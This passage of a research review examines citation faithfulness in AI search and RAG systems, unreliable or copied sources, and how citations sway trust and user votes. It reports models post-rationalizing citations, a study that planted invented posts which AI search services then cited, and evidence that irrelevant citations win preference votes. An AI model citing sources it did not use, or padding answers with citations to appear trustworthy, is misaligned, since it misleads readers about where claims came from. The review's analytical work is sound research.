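Most audits test only the second condition. To show why the third is hard to test, Wallat and colleagues imagine a model asked to name the capital of Germany, given one document saying that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead generates the answer from its training and then finds a document that agrees, which is called post-rationalization, it writes the same sentence with the same citation. A reader could detect this only if the model also cited the nightlife document for mentioning Berlin, since that document doesn't support the sentence.

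Systems that write an answer first and find sources afterwards fail the third condition by design. A model that cites as it writes may meet it, but is not guaranteed to.

Wallat and colleagues derive two testable predictions from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant facts in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or rely on something else, such as another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

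### Planting words in the wrong document

Their experiment tests the second prediction:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a few cited words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append them to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for those words.

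An unrelated passage that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" gives no evidence about which penguin is the biggest. A model that cites the passage for that answer is probably matching words.

The researchers ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from documents. Between 63% and 70% of the new answers repeated the original statement. Among those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the researchers had added the words to a random passage, 57% when the passage was one it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else.

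Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of the passages they planted were cited. They summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which the test did not measure. The planted passages ended with words copied from the model's own answer, which ordinary passages don't. The test therefore shows how easily matching words can attract a citation, but gives little evidence of how often they did so in the original answers. The researchers also tested only one model, and they caution that the added text might change how a model arrives at its answer.

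### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

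A raw count of such cases can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without them and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

When the researchers add the words to a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for a claim, the second term is always zero. Deleting the words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to give the same answer whenever it received the same input, so it again does not cite the passage for that claim.

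The researchers had to take each random passage from a different question, so these passages needed a real control. Without planted words, the model and three related models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of these passages had a citation before the planting, and 79% to 90% had one afterward if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, so the attributable rate by that measure is negative. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim itself, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

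The control doesn't overturn the earlier figure of 57%. That figure comes from passages that the model had not cited, so the rate without planting should be close to zero there too, provided that Command R+ gives the same answer to the same input. The choice of which answers to count affects the figure more. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words they would have planted reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they planted nothing. Since repetition doesn't show that the planting worked, they saw no reason to leave out answers that didn't repeat the words. Counting the answers that Wallat and colleagues left out would lower their 57% to between 36% and 40%, if none of those answers cited the planted passage.

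Even that is well above the smaller model's rates. One possible reason is that Command R+ can attach several citations to the same words, so it could add the planted passage and keep the original one, while Qwen could cite only one of them.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
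| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These are the attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains RAGTruth's lower rates.

The last three columns show search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct final answers. The training did not make their citations more faithful. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was an increase, for R-Search on RAGTruth. This makes sense because none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited. However, the agents had to work from five fixed passages and might cite differently when they run their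 own searches. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows the planted words.

They also acknowledge a less worrying explanation for the results. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the claim's words, so the model may have cited it because of that instruction. This explains the Heath Ledger case poorly, because the planted fragment names neither the role nor the film, but the researchers did not check by hand how often it might explain the other cases.

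### Looking inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* examined the computation that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. The model was instructed to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. In one run, the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document was the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, the question was the same but the document was an unrelated fact of the same form. After writing "Kampala", the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

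The study used activation patching, which copies selected internal values from one run into the other to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The effect of a copy is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how much more likely the model is to produce the bracket than the full stop in one of three conditions: after the copying, with the irrelevant document, or with the relevant one. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the model's tendency to cite, and 0 means they had no effect.

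The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation. These values apparently carry a signal that the same name appeared in the document. Many later components also contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but single components typically restored only 10% to 30% of it.

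If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the values at the answer should be among the most important. The study found that they were not, and suggests that the model may decide to cite in parallel with writing the answer. The evidence is mixed, because the study also describes signals gathering at the end of the answer, just before the model cites.

The researchers then changed the strength of the components they had found. Amplifying them by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. Reducing some of them to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components clearly affect citing, but they seem to control how much the model cites rather than which documents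 it cites. In the single-document test, amplifying them also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents.

The study tested only one small model and did not trace how the model produced its answers, so it can't show that the answers ignored the documents. The irrelevant documents were also about other subjects. A document that mentions Uganda but doesn't give its capital would test the name-matching shortcut more directly.

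A model can also use memory and reading together. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It measured activity in the parts of each model that read the input and the parts thought to hold stored knowledge, at the moment the model wrote a citation number. The stored-knowledge parts were more active when the cited source supported the sentence. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was using its memory to confirm what it read. If so, a single sentence can draw on both memory and the document. The study compared supported with unsupported citations, so it doesn't show how many were faithful.

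One can also ask a model where its answer came from, as Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did with four open models in *Context or Knowledge*. When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document it was given names the capital or is about something else. It then names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

The researchers tested whether the model was rereading the document to report its source. A language model stores the results of processing earlier text and uses them as it continues. After the model answered, but before asking about the answer's source, the researchers deleted or replaced the stored results for the document. The reported source never changed. They then swapped the stored results for the question and answer between two runs that had both answered "Paris". Every reported source then matched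 the run the swapped results came from.

The model's report therefore depends on a trace left from answering, which is a better basis than a guess made afterwards. But Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the trace shows that the model used the document or only that a suitable document was available. They also kept only runs in which the model had first reported the expected source, so their results don't show how often such reports are accurate.

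### Removing parts of the input

Another way to test whether a model used a sentence is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built *ContextCite* around this idea. They distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a page and gets a date wrong, a search for support may find nothing, but contributive attribution should lead to the passage it misread.

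ContextCite removes a random selection of sentences from the input and calculates how likely the model would then be to write the same statement. It repeats this with other selections and fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, and b is a constant. Each v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and each w is the score of the corresponding sentence. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method favours solutions in which most scores are zero, which lets it work with few trials. One example needed 32 trials for an input of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses other ways to reduce the computation needed to remove sentences one at a time, such as running the trials on a smaller model, though the scores then reflect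 the original model less accurately.

Suppose only one retrieved page, the county history website, has a sentence giving the year the Carrow Point lighthouse opened. The model assigns "1871" a probability of 95% with that sentence in its input and 20% without it, so the sentence scores about 4.3 on the formula's scale. If the probability stayed at 95% without the sentence, the score would be zero, which would suggest that the model produced the date from memory.

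That conclusion would be wrong if another page, such as the lighthouse society's, also gave the date as 1871. Removing either page alone would not change the answer, because the model could still get the date from the other, so each page would look unnecessary even though the model needed one of them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long illustrated documents, where a report may give a number in a chart and repeat it in the text. One survey result, 92%, appeared in four places. In 19.5% of one benchmark's test questions, a required fact also appeared outside the place the benchmark listed as its source.

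For each of four models, the researchers then took questions with such copies that the model had answered correctly. They covered the listed source, and in a separate run they covered every copy they knew of. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was covered but not when every known copy was. Someone who covered only the listed source would have concluded that it was unnecessary in all of these cases. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect appeared in all four. The copies also affected ContextCite, which divided the credit among them and gave the listed source about a third of the score it would get for a fact without copies. Websites often repeat one another, so the problem probably affects web search as well, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

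Covering every copy of a fact can show that the answer depended on finding it somewhere in the input but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model used. The model's memory causes a similar problem because it acts as another copy that can't be covered. A model that has memorized the capital of Germany will still answer "Berlin" after someone removes the document, even if it originally took the answer from there. For well-known facts, removing text therefore can't show whether a citation meets the third condition for faithfulness.

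### Whether it matters that the model used the source

In commercial products, the page cited for a claim is often not a plausible source for it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 opening messages from those conversations to the companies' models. They split the answers into single claims and looked for support first in the citation right after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the system had retrieved but not cited.

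The attached citation supported 30% to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the model retrieved but didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support on any page and may have come from memory. The study measured whether pages supported the claims, so it can't show that a model used a particular page. But when only an uncited page contains a claim, that page or the model's memory is a likelier source than the cited page.

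There is a good argument that it doesn't matter whether the model used a cited page, as long as the page supports the sentence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it. A reader can still check the lighthouse's opening date on the county history website, however the model arrived at it. Historians may also write from memory and look up references afterwards, which is generally accepted if the references are good.

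Khan and Bhuyan reply that post-rationalization defeats a careful reader's check, because the reader finds the claim's wording on the page and is reassured. Their main example doesn't show this. The cartoon summary doesn't include the name of the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, so a careful reader would see that it doesn't support the answer, and an ordinary test of support would also catch the error. If unfaithful citations do a separate harm, that harm must also occur when the source supports the sentence.

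A stronger objection is that citations added afterwards can leave out contrary evidence. Suppose the system retrieves the county history, which says the lighthouse opened in 1871, and a harbour record that says 1873. If the model generates the 1871 date from its training and then searches for a page that matches, it will cite the county history and may never mention the harbour record. The cited page does support the date, but a reader who assumes that the model compared the two pages is mistaken. We accept historians adding references afterwards partly because we expect them to mention conflicting sources.

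An answer with faithful citations can still omit contrary evidence. A model could take the date from the county history, cite it faithfully and leave out the harbour record, because faithfulness only requires that the cited page influenced the statement. To find such omissions, someone has to read the pages the system retrieved but did not cite.

Unfaithful citations can also mislead readers about how reliable a system is. A model that writes from memory and then looks for matching sources will cite well on familiar subjects, where its memory is usually right. Those results are weak evidence of how it will do on a recent event or an obscure subject, where it needs to read the sources. They would be stronger evidence if the model had based its answers on the sources it cites.

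An unused source matters less when the reader can check it. Someone who opens the page and understands it can judge whether it supports the sentence, even if the model didn't use it. Readers who don't open the page, or can't follow it, are relying on the model to have read it properly. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where documents are complex and simply comparing the sentence with the source may not be enough. Readers in those fields may assume the answer came from the cited document when the model answered from memory.

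They argue that a faithful model that answers from memory should either cite itself or leave out the citation. This would be more honest about the answer's origin, but it would take away a page the reader could have checked. A label such as "supporting source found afterwards" would keep the page available. Systems that search for sources after writing could add such a label now, since the order of events is known. A model that cites as it writes would first need a reliable record of where each statement came from, which neither its own reports nor the tests researchers have tried so far can provide.

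## Supported sentences that are wrong because the source is poor or one-sided

Suppose someone asks when visitors can climb the tower at Carrow Point. The system finds a page by the lighthouse society that lists the tower as open every Saturday, and repeats this with a citation. The page is real, it supports the sentence, and the model used it. But the society wrote the page in 2019, and the tower closed permanently after a storm in 2022. A reader who follows the link will find the same outdated information and may travel to the tower only to find it closed.

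A sentence can match its cited page and still be false, because the page itself may be wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and measured support and accuracy separately in its AI Overviews. A classifier checked the statements against the cited pages, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against criteria that physicians had written for each question. After correction for the classifier's errors, the pages supported about 57% of the cited statements. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy, and those with better support were no more accurate. The classifier disagreed with people on 19% of a sample of statements, so the study could have missed a weak link between support and accuracy.

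### Unreliable pages

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded the pages that AI systems cite. They put 100 questions, on subjects from shopping to public debates, to eight language models with search, three AI search tools and ordinary Google Search. This produced 3,996 sources. A model judge gave each page 1 to 5 points on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, ownership, authorship, the site's reputation and clear layout. The overall score is

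score = 100 × (1.5C + P) / 47.5

where C is the sum of the three content scores and P is the sum of the other five.

GPT-5 came first with 89.1. The other eleven systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, with Google Search seventh at 79.9. The order of those eleven means little, because the range of about five points equals a quarter of a point on the judge's own scale, and the judge differed from human graders by an average of 0.4 to 0.9 points on single measures. The researchers had tuned the judge on just 45 hand-graded pages. One of the researchers also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

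Models that choose better sources do not always report them more accurately. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source in 8% of cases but misrepresented the pages it cited in 42%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%. Readers may not be able to tell from an answer's text how good its sources are. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

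In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) checked whether four chat assistants cited sites with a record of spreading falsehoods. The study, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers put each claim to the assistants in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the reliability of news outlets.

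| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 4% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one answer in seven included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited around 130 such sources, and about three-quarters were linked to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o gave slightly more non-credible sources to users who believed the claim (2.7% compared with 1.8%), though the margins of error overlap.

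An answer may link to a false story to refute it, so Vykopal and colleagues also counted the factual statements that non-credible sites supported. These made up no more than 1.5% of all factual statements for any assistant. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sites, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the answer's factual statements.

### Outdated and retracted work

Journals retract papers that they no longer consider reliable, but a retracted paper still supports a sentence that reports it correctly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the subject, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether a journal had retracted it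 and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, responding correctly to all five requests for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper.

The requests for an overview and for relevant articles matter most, because someone exploring a subject has no reason to ask about a retraction. For these requests, Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, ChatGPT 5 in 3, Claude and Perplexity in 6 each, and SciSpace in 8. Ordinary searches may return fewer retracted papers, because the researchers used keywords for those specific papers, most of which were unusually well known.

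A tool may rarely base answers on retracted papers because it fails to find them, rather than because it recognises that they were retracted. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, three models answered one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at finding the paper each question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect weaker search.

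### Pages written for AI systems to cite

Some people publish pages mainly so that AI systems will use them, and companies already sell this kind of exposure. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on public platforms. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days.

An invented concept is an easy case because there are no other pages about it. The researchers don't claim that anyone can reliably change the answer to any question they choose. The risk is probably greatest on obscure subjects, where a search may find only a few posts.

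### Several marks, one original

Three citations after a sentence can look like three confirmations even when they all depend on one source. If two travel sites copied a tower's height from a misprinted tourist leaflet, a reader who checks the leaflet and both sites will find the same wrong figure each time. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a judge that traces every page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for the claim. The leaflet and the two travel sites have the same root, so the judge counts them as one source.

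Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had near-copies at other outlets. The real share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched those in it, and the software could not recognise copies that a language model had reworded.

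They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, with either one news report or three identical copies of it from different outlets. Going from one report to three copies raised the share of claims accepted from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% with just one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

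The researchers also added a note that the three copies were a single source. The small models' results did not change significantly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. That looks like an overcorrection, because three copies should count as much as one report, and Gemini had accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time.

A model may also identify two sources as having the same origin and still count them as independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often leads to several publications. For three claims, GPT-5.5 always identified which of two new papers came from an independent trial. But when it weighed the evidence in separate runs, it always counted a second paper from the original trial as independent confirmation. On two further claims, an instruction to group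 papers by trial reduced this error from four runs in five to none. Five claims are too few to establish how common the error is.

### True sources from one side

An answer can mislead even if all its sources are reliable and all its sentences are true. Suppose a council is debating whether to demolish the Carrow Point lighthouse. If an answer about the proposal cites three reliable reports on the cost of repairs and none on the value of keeping the tower, a reader who checks each citation will find nothing wrong.

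In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Before a referendum on resuming accession talks, five reviewers trained in the social sciences examined 187 answers written with web search. They flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the answers, usually as untrustworthy, though most flags came from a single reviewer. Flagging individual sources can't show whether an answer as a whole is unbalanced, so the researchers recommend a separate check for balance.

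Across 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The news outlets it did cite had audiences somewhat to the right of the population, though this does not show that any particular article was slanted. When the researchers put the same questions to the same model a few days apart with a different output format, the lean disappeared and RÚV received 50 citations in each of two runs. Adding a list of trusted sites to the instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

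Better sources don't necessarily make an answer more open about disagreement. On *SourceBench*'s debate questions, GPT-5 covered the widest range of views but scored 0.38 for acknowledging that a question was disputed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72, though its source quality score was much lower than GPT-5's.

### What a system could display

A system could show the date and type of each source, mark retracted papers, group pages with the same origin and point out where sources disagree. Marking retracted papers is among the easier of these to automate. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking papers against PubMed and Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. They suggest that general-purpose systems flag retracted papers instead of excluding them, because a user may be interested in a paper's history.

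Labelling the type of source takes more judgement. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, uses six categories, including primary, scholarly and commercial sources, and a separate flag for state-controlled media. It flags Al Jazeera but not the BBC, which some readers would dispute. A visible label would at least let them see how the system had classified each source.

There is little direct evidence that such labels help readers reach more accurate beliefs. Einarsson and colleagues favour disclosing where information comes from but describe their remedies as "argued rather than tested". *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of factuality indicators for chatbots, states that the best way to design source indicators is unclear.

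According to the research summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), warning labels in other settings modestly reduce belief in disputed content but make unlabelled items nearby seem more credible, even when researchers have explained the labelling policy. A reader who sees "retracted" beside one paper might therefore assume that the system has checked all the others.

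*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested showing users the passages behind an answer, the links between its statements and sources, or relevant aspects the answer had left out. Source passages raised trust most, but only on factual or technical questions. Users largely ignored them on subjective questions, where the choice of sources can matter a lot. Users' trust also did not always match the quality of the answer.

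### The case for citing a weak source openly

If a system's only source for a claim is a marketing blog, citing the blog is better than making the claim without a citation, because the reader can see that the claim comes from a seller and discount it. Open citations also let outsiders examine a system's choices, as Einarsson and colleagues did in Iceland.

But readers can discount only the weaknesses they recognise. They may distrust a tabloid because of its name, while a retracted paper, a planted post on a familiar platform or a copied news report can look respectable. Readers won't necessarily be able to tell from the writing either. In the Icelandic study, answers with flagged sources did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read or how often they answered the question.

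A system can also report that it lacks a good source. When the Icelandic service used only its archive of expert-written articles from 2011 to 2013, reviewers judged that it answered the question 49% of the time, compared with 92% for web search. In most of the failures, the service reported that the archive had too little information. A larger, more current archive would let it answer more questions without sending readers to pages the reviewers had rejected.

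## How citations change readers' trust and preferences

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if the reader never opens the source. Some researchers have measured this by asking people how much they trust answers with and without citations. Others have recorded which of two cited answers people prefer. AI companies use such preferences to train models, so they also affect the answers other people get.

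### Zero, one or five citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Software shortened long answers to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five, and randomly decided whether the citations would be valid or random. Valid citations were the top results of a Google search for the finished answer, while random ones were web addresses found for other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its address only when they moved the mouse over it.

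Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Better answers can't explain the increase, because ChatGPT wrote the answers the same way for everyone and the software added the citations afterwards. However, the increase is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because they were calculated as if all 3,040 ratings were independent. Only about 300 people gave those ratings, and some people are more trusting than others.

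### Random citations compared with none

According to the paper's abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The data don't clearly show this. Ding and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression that also took account of age, education and other personal characteristics:

change in trust = 0.394 × (has citations) − 0.268 × (citations are random)

Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. Valid citations therefore raised trust by 0.394 points, and random ones by 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points. The paper includes no significance test for the 0.126 figure. With groups of this size, its standard error would be about 0.1 even if all the ratings were independent, so the true effect of random citations could be zero.

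The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. These averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The comparison is also inconclusive because participants may have chosen to check answers they already doubted.

Even the gap in trust between valid and random citations is puzzling. The citation numbers looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over one, which participants did for only about a tenth of the cited answers. For those answers to lower the group's average by 0.268, seeing a random address would have had to lower an answer's rating by nearly three points. The checked answers averaged 7.55, which is much too high for a drop of that size. One bad link might also have reduced trust in later answers, but Ding and colleagues tested for this and found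 no significant change. Part of the gap may therefore be chance, if the people who received random citations happened to be less trusting.

### Checking and distrust

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one. "Checking" here means moving the mouse over the citation number, which reveals the source's address but not the page, so these figures don't show that anyone read a source.

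Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. Ding and colleagues relate this to an idea they take from the philosopher Annette Baier, that people monitor others less when they trust them. On that view, participants checked because they already had doubts. But checking could also have lowered their trust, for example if the address looked unsuitable for the question. Because participants chose what to check, the experiment shows only a correlation and can't separate these explanations, although the abstract describes the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked.

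### Links in AI search answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, registered their plan in advance and ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults who broadly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to the same nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw the same text with links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale, and the trust score was the average of these ratings. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend.

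Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The researchers reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times to estimate how often chance alone would produce such differences. This gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, so the effects are probably real, but they are small. The increase in trust is about 1.5% of the scale's width, compared with about 4% for a single citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

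The choice of queries may explain some of that difference. Many people already have firm views on gun control and immigration, and links had no significant effect on trust in answers about either. Similarly, when Łajewska and Balog asked people to compare two answers, first without explanations and then with them, some who felt confident about the topic dismissed or overlooked the explanations.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed whether Google had found web content similar to a statement. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, which was more than links had raised it. A company that wants its product to appear trustworthy therefore has more reason to add links than to mark doubtful sentences.

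### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". They tested this within the group that saw links, using seven of the nine answers. Each participant saw three of the seven, chosen at random, with one link replaced by a bad one. The bad link was broken in five of the answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two.

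The bad links changed trust by −0.021 points and willingness to share by −0.008, but neither change was significant. Given the margin of error, trust is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.05, so a bad link probably removed at most about half the benefit of having links. The evidence for irrelevant links alone is much weaker, because their estimated effect of −0.009 has a margin of error of about 0.13 in either direction, which is larger than the whole effect of adding links. The experiment also didn't test answers in which every link was bad, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that people rarely notice or mind one broken link.

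The researchers had left out two answers because Google's original versions already contained errors. One was about government policies to fight inflation, but it included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising spending, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer too. This is only one example, but it shows the harm more directly than a swapped link does, because the answer itself was wrong.

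Citations can also make people more doubtful of wrong claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot answered questions about data, and its citations opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis. With these citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did without any explanation. The paper suggests the window made the evidence easier to use than the computer code another group saw. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a citation revealed only an address, which gave participants little help in spotting a wrong answer.

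### Which answers people vote for

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which of two answers users preferred, rather than how much they trusted a single answer. On the researchers' public website, a user asked a question, two anonymous models with web search replied side by side, and the user could vote for the better reply. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025.

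To estimate what influenced the votes, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + β(x_A − x_B))

Here, s is each AI model's general strength, and x is a feature of its answer, such as the number of citations. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β measures how much the feature matters after accounting for the models' strengths. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, an advantage of one unit on the study's standardised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

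Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users favored both almost equally.

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same method for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. They analysed more than 20,000 votes from researchers. The 102 people in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training before voting.

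| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general users) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and penalised those whose citations did not. They cared much less about the number of citations.

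The Search Arena result is correlational, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations win votes. An answer with more citations may also be longer or more thorough. If the language model that labeled the citations sometimes confused supporting and irrelevant pages, its mistakes would have made the two coefficients look more alike. Many of the "irrelevant" pages were also near misses, such as pages that covered a related subject or differed subtly from the claim, and users could easily have taken them for support.

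Differences in study design may explain why Search Arena also seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time, with all the citation numbers together. Search Arena users could compare two answers directly, and a longer list of sources could indicate that one model had searched more widely.

### Why researchers and general users differ

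Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A researcher who asks about their own field may know the cited papers and notice when one doesn't fit. SciArena shows authors and years in the text, so a specialist may recognise a paper without opening it. Someone asking an unfamiliar question on a general website has less knowledge to judge the citations by.

The two sites also obtained their sources differently. SciArena gave both models the same 30 extracts from scientific papers, so a longer citation list didn't mean one model had found more evidence. On Search Arena, the models relied on their own web searches, so more citations could be a reasonable, if unreliable, sign of a better search.

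The tasks differed as well. Someone reviewing scientific literature wants to know which paper showed what, so a wrong citation makes the answer less useful. Only about a fifth of Search Arena's questions asked for a specific fact, and many others asked for advice, analysis or creative writing. The number of citations had its largest effect on questions that called for analysis and no significant effect on requests for practical instructions.

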